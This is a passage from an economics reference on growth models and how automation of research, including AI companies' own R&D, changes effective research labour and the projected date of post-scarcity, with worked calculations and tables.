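In a fully endogenous model such as Romer's, where β is 0, growth stays at 2% only if research labour stays constant. If the number of researchers increases tenfold and λ is 1, growth rises permanently to 20% a year, and the time to post-scarcity falls from 115 years to 11.5.

In the semi-endogenous worked example, where research labour grows 6% a year and β is 3, growth also jumps to 20% on the first day. But ideas then get harder to find so quickly that growth falls below 4% within ten years. Reaching the threshold still takes 16,650 research-years, which the larger workforce completes in about 77 years. The tenfold rise in research labour therefore saves 38 years in this model, compared with 104 in the other.

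### Second-wave models: research spread over more products

A third family of models, called second-wave or second-generation, keeps Romer's assumption that a constant research effort can sustain constant growth, but lets the effort spread over more and more products. Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who noticed in the 1930s that inventors often find many solutions to the same problem. Gilfillan had found a book showing 20 ways to do the job of James Watt's guide for a piston rod. Young argued that a larger market pays for more of these alternatives, each of which needs its own research to keep improving.

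If the bakery chain doubled its number of cooks, they would work on twice as many kinds of bread, with the same number of cooks on each. Each kind would improve at the same rate as before, and customers would gain only a wider choice.

In symbols, let N be the number of product lines and Q their average quality:

A = Q × N^(1/(θ − 1))

growth rate of Q = q₀ × (S / N) ÷ (S₀ / N₀)

Here q₀ is today's rate of quality improvement, and θ measures how easily one product substitutes for another. The higher θ is, the less extra variety is worth. The effect of more research labour on long-run growth depends on how N, the number of product lines, responds. If N rises in proportion to research labour, S/N stays constant, and even a tenfold rise in research labour leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. The model becomes fully endogenous again if N is fixed.

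Young's model shows why N might keep pace. A firm pays a fixed cost before it can sell a product, and the cost rises exponentially with the improvement it aims for:

cost = f × e^(µ × improvement factor)

In this formula f and µ are constants, and an improvement factor of 1.02 means a product 2% better than the last generation. Raising quality by 1% raises the firm's costs by µ × improvement factor per cent and its sales by θ − 1 per cent. New firms enter until profits only just cover the fixed cost, and at that point each firm does best where the two percentages are equal. So

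improvement factor = (θ − 1) ÷ µ

Population size does not appear because a larger market attracts more firms until each has the same sales as before and so makes the same choice.

Other papers reached the same result through related mechanisms. In Howitt's 1999 paper *Steady endogenous growth with population and R & D inputs growing*, rising demand spreads across more products, so the reward for any one innovation does not rise with population. In Pietro Peretto's 1998 paper *Technological Change and Population Growth*, firms likewise enter or leave until expected profit per firm returns to its original level. Dinopoulos and Thompson (1998) found that larger economies can still grow faster during a transition, which might explain the acceleration of the early industrial era. A sudden rise in research labour could therefore raise growth until the number of product lines caught up.

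Dating the tenfold rise requires values for θ and for today's mix of quality and variety. In *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) set θ to 4 and population growth to 1% a year. In their calibration to US data, better quality contributes 1.67 percentage points of the 2% growth and extra variety 0.33. If research labour and product lines both rise tenfold at once, the added variety multiplies output per person by 10^(1/3), or about 2.15. Growth then continues at 2%, and output per person reaches the threshold in about 77 years.

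This matches the answer in the semi-endogenous example only by coincidence. A tenfold rise in research labour eventually raises output by a factor of 10^(λ/β) in the semi-endogenous model and 10^(1/(θ − 1)) in the second-wave model, and both exponents are one third in these examples. If θ were 10, the second-wave model would reach the threshold in 102 years. If the threshold counted only quality, the model would reach it in 138 years with or without the extra researchers.

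The two families differ far more when research labour stops growing. In Aghion and colleagues' calibration, cutting population growth from 1% to zero lowers long-run growth only to 1.78%.

| Family | What sustains growth | Long-run growth after a tenfold rise in S | Years to the threshold after the rise | Years with no rise, if S stays at today's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully endogenous | A constant number of researchers | 20% | 11.5 | 115 |
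| Semi-endogenous | A growing number of researchers | 2% | 77 | 16,650 |
| Second-wave | A constant number of researchers per product | 2% | 77 | 129 |

The enormous time savings from assuming a stagnant human workforce therefore depend on the semi-endogenous equation and are much smaller under a second-wave equation.

### Trammell on automation in second-wave models

Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth use the semi-endogenous equation. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a forum post summarising his 2025 working paper, counts Davidson's report and his own review with Korinek among them. He worries that people in the effective altruism community, who use these forecasts to set priorities, have settled on the equation partly by accident, because Jones, its main proponent, happens to be interested in AI and the long-term future.

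In the rival models, research effort per product determines growth, so an economy could grow faster by making fewer products. Trammell found this problem while working out what automation would do in those models. Suppose the workforce is constant, quality improvements account for all of the 2% growth, and θ is 4. Dropping half of all product lines cuts output per person by 21%, but each remaining line gets twice the researchers and improves at 4% a year. The economy makes up the loss in under twelve years and reaches the threshold in 63 years instead of 115. Dropping 90% of lines shortens the time to about 15 years, and dropping 99% shortens it to less than two.

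Trammell shows that almost all second-wave models allow infinite output in an arbitrarily short time if the range of products shrinks fast enough. He grants that this result requires researchers to switch products instantly and the range of products to shrink smoothly towards zero. Even with realistic frictions, though, a much narrower range would be enormously desirable, and any country, or even a firm or a charity, could have tried it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a Stanford working paper, estimates that under standard assumptions, permanently cutting product variety to early modern levels would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in the level of consumption.

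Trammell sees two ways to respond, and they lead to opposite conclusions about automation.

One way to avoid the problem is to assume that extra research on a single product soon achieves very little. Young's model does this by making costs rise exponentially with the size of the improvement. In the extreme case, the efficiency of making a product can grow no faster than some ceiling, however many people or machines work on it. Trammell finds this plausible, since perhaps no team, however brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. With a ceiling of 4% a year, reaching the threshold would take at least 58 years no matter how many automated researchers there were, leaving aside any gains from greater product variety.

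If production were automated as well, robots could build more robots, so output would grow exponentially even if efficiency stayed constant. Rising efficiency would speed up the robots' replication, and the growth rate would then grow exponentially too. The growth rate would have no upper limit, but output would not become infinite at any finite date. If growth started at 10% a year and that rate rose by 2% of itself each year, output would reach ten times today's level after 19 years, compared with 23 years at a constant 10%. Over that period, the starting rate matters much more than the acceleration.

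Automation has a more dramatic effect in the semi-endogenous model. A shortage of researchers holds growth back there, so automating enough of research and production makes growth explosive, even if the automation is incomplete. Automating research alone has a smaller effect. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with λ/β at one third, growth would rise temporarily while capital moved into research, then settle at half the population growth rate, up from a third before automation.

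The other response is to accept that economies have wasted most of their research because firms seeking new patents and trade secrets keep developing slightly different versions of the same thing. Automated researchers that coordinated on a narrow range of products could then produce extremely fast growth without building anything or copying themselves, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago. Trammell considers this much less plausible than a ceiling.

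His best guess is that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the long fall in progress per researcher. He gives the second-wave account some weight because many growth theorists believe it. He discounts their number somewhat because theorists who think Jones solved the problem in 1995 have moved on, so the people still writing about it are disproportionately those who disagree. The 2026 working paper is more critical of the second-wave account. Its abstract calls severely diminishing returns "empirically questionable" and concludes that the spread of products is not the main reason why larger populations have not brought faster growth.

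Short-lived profits also limit growth in some of these models. An innovator earns profits only until somebody else improves on the product, so faster innovation leaves less time to recover the cost. Trammell and Korinek point out that many such models already treat capital as the only input to research, in effect assuming full automation, and still do not predict explosive growth. Cheap machine researchers would not remove this limit while research depends on private profit, but publicly funded research might escape it.

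It also matters which kind of research the machines do. In Aghion and colleagues' model, existing firms improve their products and new firms launch new ones. The rate of improvement depends on the cost of launching a product divided by the cost of improving one. Automation that cut both costs by the same proportion would therefore leave long-run growth unchanged. They find that a 10% subsidy for improvement raises growth by almost half a point, while a 10% subsidy for new products lowers it by about 0.43 points, because more entrants mean a smaller market for each firm. Costs enter the growth formula in the same way as subsidies, so automation that made only improvement 10% cheaper would move the threshold from 115 years to about 92. If it made only launching 10% cheaper, the date would slip to about 147. (Both dates ignore the adjustment period.)

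### What the evidence can separate

The aggregate record is strong evidence against the fully endogenous family, as Jones argued, but it helps much less in choosing between the other two. Growth can stay steady while research labour rises either because research gets harder or because product lines multiply along with the researchers. Trammell also mentions two explanations outside both families, that more effort now goes into rent-seeking and that red tape has made researchers less productive.

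Estimating λ and β does not help us choose the equation either, because we can estimate only their ratio from steady growth. Trammell and Korinek note that some second-wave models amount to setting both parameters close to zero.

Evidence on single products looked more decisive, but its implications are disputed. The simplest second-wave models predict that a constant number of researchers working on one product will improve it at a constant rate. Bloom and colleagues found instead that improving chips or crops at a constant rate takes ever more researchers. Aghion and colleagues accept this finding but reject the inference that constant growth in the whole economy must also take ever more researchers. For example, film cameras became harder to improve, but then digital cameras arrived with plenty of room for improvement. If new products keep replacing ones that have become hard to improve,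 research on every product can get harder while the economy grows at a constant rate.

Their argument needs each new product to start at a quality proportional to the current average. If new products started at a fixed quality instead, the gains would be lost whenever an old product disappeared, and the model would become semi-endogenous. They cite a study that found more recent cohorts of US manufacturing plants were more productive than earlier ones. This fits the assumption, but it does not show that each new product brings as much room for improvement as the last, which constant growth forever would require.

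Counts of firms support the second-wave account. Aghion and colleagues cite Laincz and Peretto (2006), who found that the number of US firms rises with population and that the number of research workers per firm is roughly stable. Ji and Seater (2019) list that paper among several they regard as strong empirical support for second-generation models. The finding is hard to reconcile with Ekerdt and Wu's count of US researchers. If the number of firms grows in proportion to population while the share of workers in research more than doubles, as in their count, researchers per firm should roughly double. The two studies may define researchers differently or cover different periods. Firms are also only a rough proxy for product lines, since many firms make hundreds of products.

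Research subsidies are also hard to use as a test. They do not change the long-run growth rate in semi-endogenous models, but their effect differs across second-wave models. A proportional subsidy has no effect on growth in Young's model and raises it in Howitt's, while *The Long-Run Growth Effects of R&D Subsidies* (Segerstrom, 1998) finds that it lowers growth for a wide range of parameter values. Slow adjustment makes the test harder still. If research labour doubled in the worked example, growth would still be about 2.35% after twenty years, which would be hard to tell from a permanent rise in noisy data.

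On this evidence, the semi-endogenous equation is the better default. It accounts for both the aggregate record and the product studies without assuming an endless supply of new products, and it does not imply that society could become rich by abolishing most of its product lines. The evidence is not strong enough to justify ignoring the alternative, especially in forecasts where the human workforce stops growing.

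### Identifying the family behind a published estimate

A model's label is a poor guide to its equation. *Product Variety* (Aghion and Howitt, 2008) uses "second wave" for innovation-based models in general, including Romer's, which this report classes as fully endogenous. Trammell and Korinek discuss second-wave models under the heading of fully endogenous models.

A safer way to classify a model is to work out how it behaves. If growth fades towards zero when research labour is held constant forever, the model is semi-endogenous. If growth continues at a constant rate, the next test is to double research labour. In the long run, growth doubles in a fully endogenous model with λ = 1, but returns to its old rate in a second-wave model where product lines keep pace. Reading the equation is often quicker. A positive β, or a φ below 1, on the economy's total stock of ideas points to a semi-endogenous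 model. Second-wave models usually divide research labour by the number of products or firms, or by population, so they may measure research as a share of the workforce or of GDP rather than as a number of researchers.

Parameters estimated for one family of equations can give absurd dates in another. For example, β = 3 is estimated from total research labour. Using it in an equation based on researchers per product counts the same fall in research productivity twice, once as rising difficulty and once as growth in the number of products. If total research labour and the number of product lines both grow 6% a year, researchers per product stay constant, growth fades, and the time to reach the threshold rises from 115 years to 16,650.

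The opposite mistake is to apply β = 0 from a second-wave model to total research labour, which makes the date too early. β can be zero in such a model because research is measured per product. If total research labour grows 6% a year, this mistake gives accelerating growth and a threshold only 34 years away, even without automation.

Applying an estimate for a single product to the whole economy causes a subtler error. In the worked example, the β of 7.2 for corn yields gives a time to post-scarcity of 262 years. But if Aghion and colleagues are right that new products replace exhausted ones, the corn estimate could be accurate while the whole economy kept growing at 2%.

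## Converting automated research into effective research labour

The earlier calculations assumed overnight doublings and tenfold rises in research labour for convenience. In practice, we must infer effective research labour, S, from observations such as a machine writing most of a company's code or finishing a job that would take a researcher half a day. This requires a model of how machine work combines with human work, and two reasonable versions of the model can give values of S that differ by a factor of 100 for the same degree of automation.

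The research multiplier M is effective research labour with automation divided by effective research labour without it. In the growth equation, M multiplies S, so automation initially multiplies the pace of new ideas by M^λ. At M = 10, ideas arrive ten times as fast if λ is 1, and about three times as fast if λ is 0.5. The multipliers below are this reference's own calculations unless a source is cited.

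### Three ways to count machine research

The simplest model, which the first section used, adds machine researchers to human ones:

S = human researchers + machine researchers

M = 1 + machine researchers ÷ human researchers

If ten machine cooks of ordinary skill join ten human cooks in the test kitchen, M is 2. M has no upper limit in this version, and research could continue without any people. M can also rise quickly from a small base. If machine work equals 1% of human work today and doubles every year, while the number of human researchers grows 6% a year, machine work exceeds human work in a little over seven years.

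If research labour simply adds up, enough poor researchers can replace any good one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, illustrates this drawback with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. On this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

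A different model treats AI as a tool that makes each person more productive:

S = m × human researchers

Here M equals m. If a program lets each cook try twice as many recipes, m is 2, but the program achieves nothing without cooks. A one-time rise in m works like the overnight doubling in the first section, but if m keeps growing, so does its effect. In the worked example, a 3% annual rise in m would make S grow 9% a year instead of 6%, and steady growth would be 3%.

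The third model divides research into tasks, such as reading, designing experiments, running them and checking the results. Machines do a share f of the tasks, and people do the rest. The gain from automation depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is near zero, research requires its tasks in nearly fixed proportions, so extra experiments add little until someone interprets them. If σ is higher, more experiments can partly make up for less interpretation.

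| Model | Effective research labour | With unlimited machine work | With no human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines added to people | Humans + machines | No limit on M | Research continues |
| AI as a multiplier on people | m × humans | M equals m | Research stops |
| Machines take over a share f of tasks, σ below 1 | Machine tasks and human tasks combined | M has a ceiling unless f is 100% | Research stops unless f is 100% |

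The three models can give the same value of M today and still lead to different predictions. If M is 2 and half the human researchers then leave, S falls by a quarter in the additive model, by a third in a task model with f = 50% and σ = 0.5, and by half in the multiplier model.

### When AI knowledge has its own growth equation

Research also improves the machines, so m is unlikely to stay constant. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, built three models that treat AI as a growing body of knowledge. One of them is a version of the multiplier model. AI knowledge multiplies the work of researchers in the rest of the economy, and general knowledge multiplies the work of AI researchers:

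growth rate of general knowledge = (AI knowledge × general researchers)^λ × (general knowledge)^(−β)

growth rate of AI knowledge = (general knowledge × AI researchers)^λ × (AI knowledge)^(−θ)

The parameter θ measures how fast AI research gets harder. Each kind of knowledge speeds up the other, while rising difficulty slows both. If λ is the same in both equations, growth settles at a steady rate when β × θ is greater than λ² and can explode when it is smaller.

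For the United States, Almeida and colleagues set β to 3.1, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy. They set θ to 0.4, based on the semiconductor industry, and λ to 0.8. If both groups of researchers grow 1% a year, general knowledge eventually grows 1.6% a year and AI knowledge 5.2%. Without the feedback from AI, general knowledge would grow only 0.26% a year with the same β and λ, so AI raises long-run growth about sixfold. But long-run growth still depends on the number of researchers. When the simulation follows US Census projections of population growth, the long-run rate for general knowledge starts at 0.8% and ends the century just below zero.

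A rate below zero cannot be right, because each growth rate in these equations is a product of positive numbers. With a shrinking workforce, growth would fall towards zero, as it does in the human-only calculation. The long-run rate is also a poor guide to when post-scarcity arrives. In Almeida and colleagues' year-by-year simulation, AI knowledge grows explosively for about a decade before slowing down, and general knowledge is still growing 2.6% a year at the end of the century.

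Almeida and colleagues conclude that AI alone may not be enough to keep accelerating the production of ideas, and that an explosion needs very specific and perhaps unlikely parameter values. However, their own values are not far from that region. With the working-paper values from Bloom and colleagues (β = 3.4 for the economy, θ = 0.2 for chips) and everything else unchanged, β × θ is 0.68, λ² is 0.64, and long-run growth of general knowledge is 20% a year instead of 1.6%. Raising λ from 0.8 to 0.83 would then lift λ² above β × θ, and growth would explode. If θ is negative, meaning that AI research gets easier as it advances, Almeida and colleagues find that growth can explode even while the number of researchers falls.

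In the other two models, AI changes the parameters of the growth equation instead of S. In one, AI helps researchers rule out dead ends, so λ rises with the logarithm of AI knowledge. Growth then explodes if the research workforce grows, collapses if it shrinks, and can reach a steady state only if the workforce stays constant. These extremes occur because λ can rise without limit. The result also depends on counting researchers in absolute numbers. If S is measured relative to today's level, as in the worked example, S/S₀ starts at 1, so a higher λ has no effect until the workforce has grown.

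In the remaining model, AI helps people to find and combine what others already know, so the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly as AI knowledge catches up with general knowledge. The model's long-run growth rate for the United States starts close to 15% a year and falls to nearly −3% as population growth declines. These figures deserve little weight because their formula includes the difference between the stocks of AI knowledge and general knowledge. Knowledge has no natural unit, so measuring it on a different scale would change the growth rate.

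AI could even make researchers less productive. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) present a model in which AI condenses existing knowledge and people turn the condensed version into new ideas. Condensing spares people from overload but discards some information that would later have proved valuable. At intermediate levels of knowledge, the loss outweighs the gain, and faster AI progress lowers research productivity. Long-run growth still rises because more people go into research. The model assumes that only people can produce fundamentally new ideas. An *Economist* article on the Hindustan Times website reports that AI models have solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, which makes this assumption harder to defend.

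### The ceiling on partial automation

Of the three ways to count machine research, the task model fits the evidence best, since machines are clearly much better at some parts of research than at others. It also puts a ceiling on M. To find it, let H be the number of human researchers, and suppose that they spread their time evenly over tasks of equal importance. The standard formula for combining the tasks is

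S = [average over all tasks of (work on each task)^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Without automation, every task gets H units of work, and the formula gives S = H.

Now let machines do unlimited work on a share f of the tasks. People move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets H ÷ (1 − f) units of work. For σ below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so the unlimited work on the automated tasks contributes zero to the average. Only the human tasks are left:

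S = [(1 − f) × (H ÷ (1 − f))^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Collecting the powers of 1 − f and dividing by H gives

largest possible M = (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli proves the same bound for AI research. Part of the gain, a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f), comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks. The rest comes from doing the automated tasks in abundance, and it disappears as σ approaches zero.

| Share of research tasks automated | Ceiling on M, σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
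|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 367 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 134,000 |

The last column uses Tadepalli's baseline value of σ, which comes from a model of AI automation by the research institute Epoch AI. Tadepalli reports that calibrated models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67. Much of the support for that range comes from data on how capital and labour substitute for each other across whole economies, so it may be weak evidence about research.

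Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the ceiling by the same factor as going from nothing to 90%, which is 10 or 100 depending on σ. So f has to be a share of research work, with each task weighted by the labour it needs, rather than a count of tasks. The ceiling also depends on people being able to move freely to the remaining tasks. A specialist whose whole job is automated may not be much use elsewhere, which would lower M.

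There is no ceiling at σ = 1. The combining formula then becomes a simple product:

S = constant × (machine work)^f × (human work)^(1 − f)

When σ = 1 and half of the tasks are automated, each hundredfold increase in machine work multiplies S by 10. When σ is below 1, each further hundredfold increase raises S by a smaller percentage than the last, and S approaches a ceiling set by the human tasks. The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. For f = 50%, it is 4 at σ = 0.5, 32 at σ = 0.8 and 1,024 at σ = 0.9.

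Almeida and colleagues describe a case from Jones with σ = 1. If machine work grows along with the economy, long-run growth is population growth divided by β − f, where f is the share of research tasks automated, so growth explodes when f reaches β. With a β of 0.66, automating 66% of research tasks would be enough. With the worked example's β of 3, even automating every research task would not make growth explode in this case, since f cannot exceed 1.

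### More capable machines and more machine labour

Nobody has unlimited machine work, so M is usually below the ceiling. Let x be the amount of machine work available, as a multiple of the work of all human researchers. At σ = 0.5, the task model gives

M = 1 ÷ (f² ÷ x + (1 − f)²)

This holds while the machines have enough capacity for the tasks they can do. Otherwise, people go back to helping with those tasks, and M is 1 + x.

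| Machine work relative to human work (x) | M if machines can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

If machines supply only as much work as the human staff, M is 2 whether they can do half the tasks or 99% of them. If machines can do only half the tasks, increasing their work from 100 to 1,000 times that of the human staff barely raises M.

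Tadepalli calls the share of tasks that machines can do "capability" and the research output from each unit of computing power "efficiency". The paper asks whether AI research could keep speeding itself up with a fixed number of people and chips, and finds that this requires two conditions:

λ × η > β

λ × µ > (1 − σ) × β

When AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by µ%. In both conditions, β refers to AI research alone.

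Gains in AI efficiency and capability cannot substitute for each other. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more work on the tasks it has already taken over, but the remaining human tasks limit total effective research labour. The supply of research labour also doesn't grow if only capability improves, because the same machines are spread over more tasks. Efficiency gains expand the supply of AI labour, just as population growth expands the supply of human researchers in a semi-endogenous model.

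Tadepalli tests the conditions by comparing each kind of progress with the growth of research staff at AI companies, which is roughly 2.4-fold a year. In the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed to keep progress accelerating. The same doubling raises the ceiling on M about 11-fold, so the capability condition is met by a wide margin. Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations that draw the inputs from plausible ranges.

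Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. That figure rests on estimates of efficiency growth that range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need and assumes that machines never take over the last human tasks. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. A forecast that extrapolates only the share of tasks AI can do will therefore tend to overestimate M.

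### Many copies or faster researchers

Machine research can grow by adding copies of a system or by making each copy faster. The difference matters only when λ is below 1, because extra copies then duplicate work, as extra people do. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make ideas arrive only ten times as fast.

A team that did everything ten times as fast would get through ten years of research in one year, duplication included, so its speed belongs outside the power of λ. With N for the number of researchers and v for their speed relative to today, the growth equation becomes

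growth rate of A = g₀ × v × (N / N₀)^λ × A^(−β)

If we include speed in S instead, we must count it as v^(1/λ). At λ = 0.5, making researchers ten times as fast has the same effect as having a hundred times as many at the old speed. Copies of one model may duplicate each other's work even more than people do, because they have had the same training and may all try the same idea. λ could therefore be lower for machines than the value estimated from human research.

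Faster thinking can also speed up research only so much, because parts of research, such as waiting for experiments to finish, do not depend on it. The size of the effect is uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post about a model made by the AI company Anthropic, offers a guess that AI progress would double if AI made researchers about 5 times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, which the post takes to mean a gain of about 40 times. If progress rises with a constant power of researchers' speed, making them ten times as fast would speed up progress 2.7 times on the first estimate and 1.5 times on the second.

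### AI research and all other research

Most evidence about automated research comes from companies that develop AI, but S covers all research that raises the economy's productivity, and AI research is only a small part of that. Suppose AI research makes up 1% of the total, and machines take it over completely and can do an unlimited amount of it. If fields of research combine in the same way as tasks, with σ = 0.5, the ceiling formula gives 0.99^(−2), so M cannot exceed about 1.02. Adding up researchers instead would be misleading, because a hundredfold rise in AI research would appear to double all research even if nobody had discovered anything new about batteries or vaccines.

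Automating AI research can have a much larger effect indirectly, by producing systems that then automate research in other fields. Almeida and colleagues model a simple version of this route with a pair of growth equations. The indirect route takes longer, and each field has its own f, which may be much lower where research requires growing crops or running clinical trials. An M measured inside an AI company should therefore be used in an equation for AI progress, not one for the whole economy.

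### Measurements from inside AI companies

Anthropic published the most systematic measure so far in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index divides the company's research and development into 378 task categories, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how far AI has automated it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the rating scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

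In August, Anthropic rated its model Claude at AL4 for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk. Outsiders cannot check the ratings because, as Tadepalli notes, Anthropic has published neither the task list nor the scores for individual tasks.

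Tadepalli's estimate of capability growth offers a comparison for the index. It uses time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, as the paper assumes, remaining human work would shrink by about 70% in six months, or by nearly 40% at the low end of Tadepalli's range for how task lengths are distributed. In the index, the share of work that Claude did not lead fell by only about a quarter between February and August. The comparison is rough because the two measures define automation differently, but it suggests that longer time horizons lead to automated work more slowly than Tadepalli's estimate implies.

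OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its staff use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher by agent use spent more than $600 a day on them at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If a day of agent time were worth a day of human time, the additive model would give M = 4.1.

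The same report gives good reasons to doubt that figure. Running time measures how long agents were active, which is weak evidence of how much they achieved. In tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was only a minimal part of what agents wrote. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but OpenAI's computing capacity also grew, so agents cannot explain the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

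Both companies rely on Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far current systems automate each. A shared list makes the companies easier to compare, but each still chooses what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET at Georgetown University, says the existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research and describes the companies' voluntary disclosures as patchy.

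### A share of the work is not a multiplier

The most common mistake with such figures is to read a share of code or tasks as a multiplier on research output. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* could be misread to mean that research is moving five times as fast, because people write only a fifth of the code.

That conclusion would follow only if people still wrote as much code as before, the machine's code were equally useful, and research consisted entirely of writing code. Suppose instead that coding takes a quarter of a researcher's time and machines save 80% of that time. This frees a fifth of the working day, and M is 1.25 if σ is near zero, or at most about 1.6 if σ is 0.5. This is Amdahl's law from computer science, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take. The Next Web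 reports that human review of the code became the constraint at Anthropic.

AI-written code may also be less valuable on average. One guess, in a 2025 post on the Redwood Research blog, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value. A reader commented on the blog that the share of work done by AI is a poor measure because having AI changes what work a company does. If a lab uses AI to run a thousand minor experiments it would otherwise have skipped, AI's share of the work rises a great deal, but the pace of discovery may hardly change.

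Counting finished papers has the same weakness. The *Economist* article describes a University of Zurich project in which AI agents write economics papers that evaluate government policies. The project's founder and a colleague used an AI verifier to check 1,000 of the papers. All had errors, and 842 had at least one severe error, which in some cases invalidated the main result. *The Economist* and the verification company Refine then used several AI models and a human reviewer to check 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026, and found a grave error in one in ten.

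The checks used different methods, so the two error rates are not directly comparable. But if only 158 of 1,000 papers are free of severe errors, counting all 1,000 overstates useful output by a factor of more than six. It overstates the contribution to S even more, because finding the 158 also takes labour. The article also cites a calculation that a paper by AI agents would need about 7,000 statistical robustness checks, compared with 50 for a paper by a human, because agents can run so many analyses in search of a significant result.

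This discount may shrink quickly. In another study in the article, AI reproduced 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Where the results differed from the originals, human errors were the cause about as often as machine errors, and the human share rose with better AI models. AI's ideas seem to be improving more slowly. A comparison of the Zurich papers with published ones found that the gap was mostly in ideas rather than execution. The newest systems still fall short on ordinary office work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reported that none of the six models it tested on tasks from the institute's own work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

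### Choosing values for f and M

Anthropic's index is the best available basis for f in AI research, but its 26% figure can't be used directly as f, because people still supervise the work it covers and AI also helps with most of the other 74%. A rough conversion is to estimate how much human time each level of automation saves. For illustration, the table assumes that supervising a task takes a quarter of the time that doing it used to take, and that AI saves a quarter of the time on collaborative tasks.

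| Reading of Anthropic's index for August 2026 | Share of human work saved | M, σ near 0 | Ceiling on M, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led tasks only, with supervision | 19.5% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| AI-led tasks only, ignoring supervision | 26% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| AI-led tasks with supervision, plus help on collaborative tasks | 35.5% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Every task at AL3 or above counted as fully automated | 90% | 10 | 100 |

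The last row reflects the share-of-tasks mistake, which overstates M by a factor of 6 to 40 relative to the row above. Without that row, the index suggests that AI raised effective research labour at Anthropic by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 2.4. This range counts only labour, so AI progress would speed up by less if λ is below 1 or if experiments must wait for computing power.

For research across the whole economy, M is probably still close to 1 in 2026. AI research is a small part of the total, and no comparable index exists for fields such as medicine or materials. Future values of M have to come from scenarios. With σ between 0 and 0.5, automating half of all research tasks gives a ceiling on M of 2 to 4, and automating 90% gives 10 to 100, provided the supply of machine work keeps up. Each scenario also needs a year for reaching its value of f, because reaching an M of 10 in 2035 gives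 a very different date for post-scarcity than reaching it in 2075.

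## Computing the date when research is automated

Turning a research multiplier into a date takes the same arithmetic as the human-only calculation. In the worked example, a tenfold rise in productivity still requires R* = 16,650 research-years, and automation changes only how fast the economy completes them. The date therefore depends on what happens to research labour after automation. It might jump once and then grow at its old rate. It might keep growing faster than before, because computing power grows faster than any human workforce. Or it might grow because productivity grows, so that the results of research speed up further research. Dates without a named source are this reference's own calculations.

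### A one-off rise in research labour

Suppose machines multiply research labour by M today, and it then grows at the old rate n. Cumulative research reaches R* after

years to the threshold = ln(1 + λ × n × R* ÷ M^λ) ÷ (λ × n)

With M = 1 and λ = 1, this is the human-only formula. For a distant threshold, the 1 inside the logarithm is negligible, and the formula gives a simple rule:

years saved ≈ ln(M) ÷ n

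| M | Years at 6% growth in research labour | Years saved | ln(M) ÷ n | Years at 1% growth | Years saved | ln(M) ÷ n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | – | – | 512 | – | – |
| 2 | 104 | 12 | 12 | 443 | 69 | 69 |
| 10 | 77 | 38 | 38 | 287 | 225 | 230 |
| 100 | 40 | 75 | 77 | 98 | 414 | 461 |

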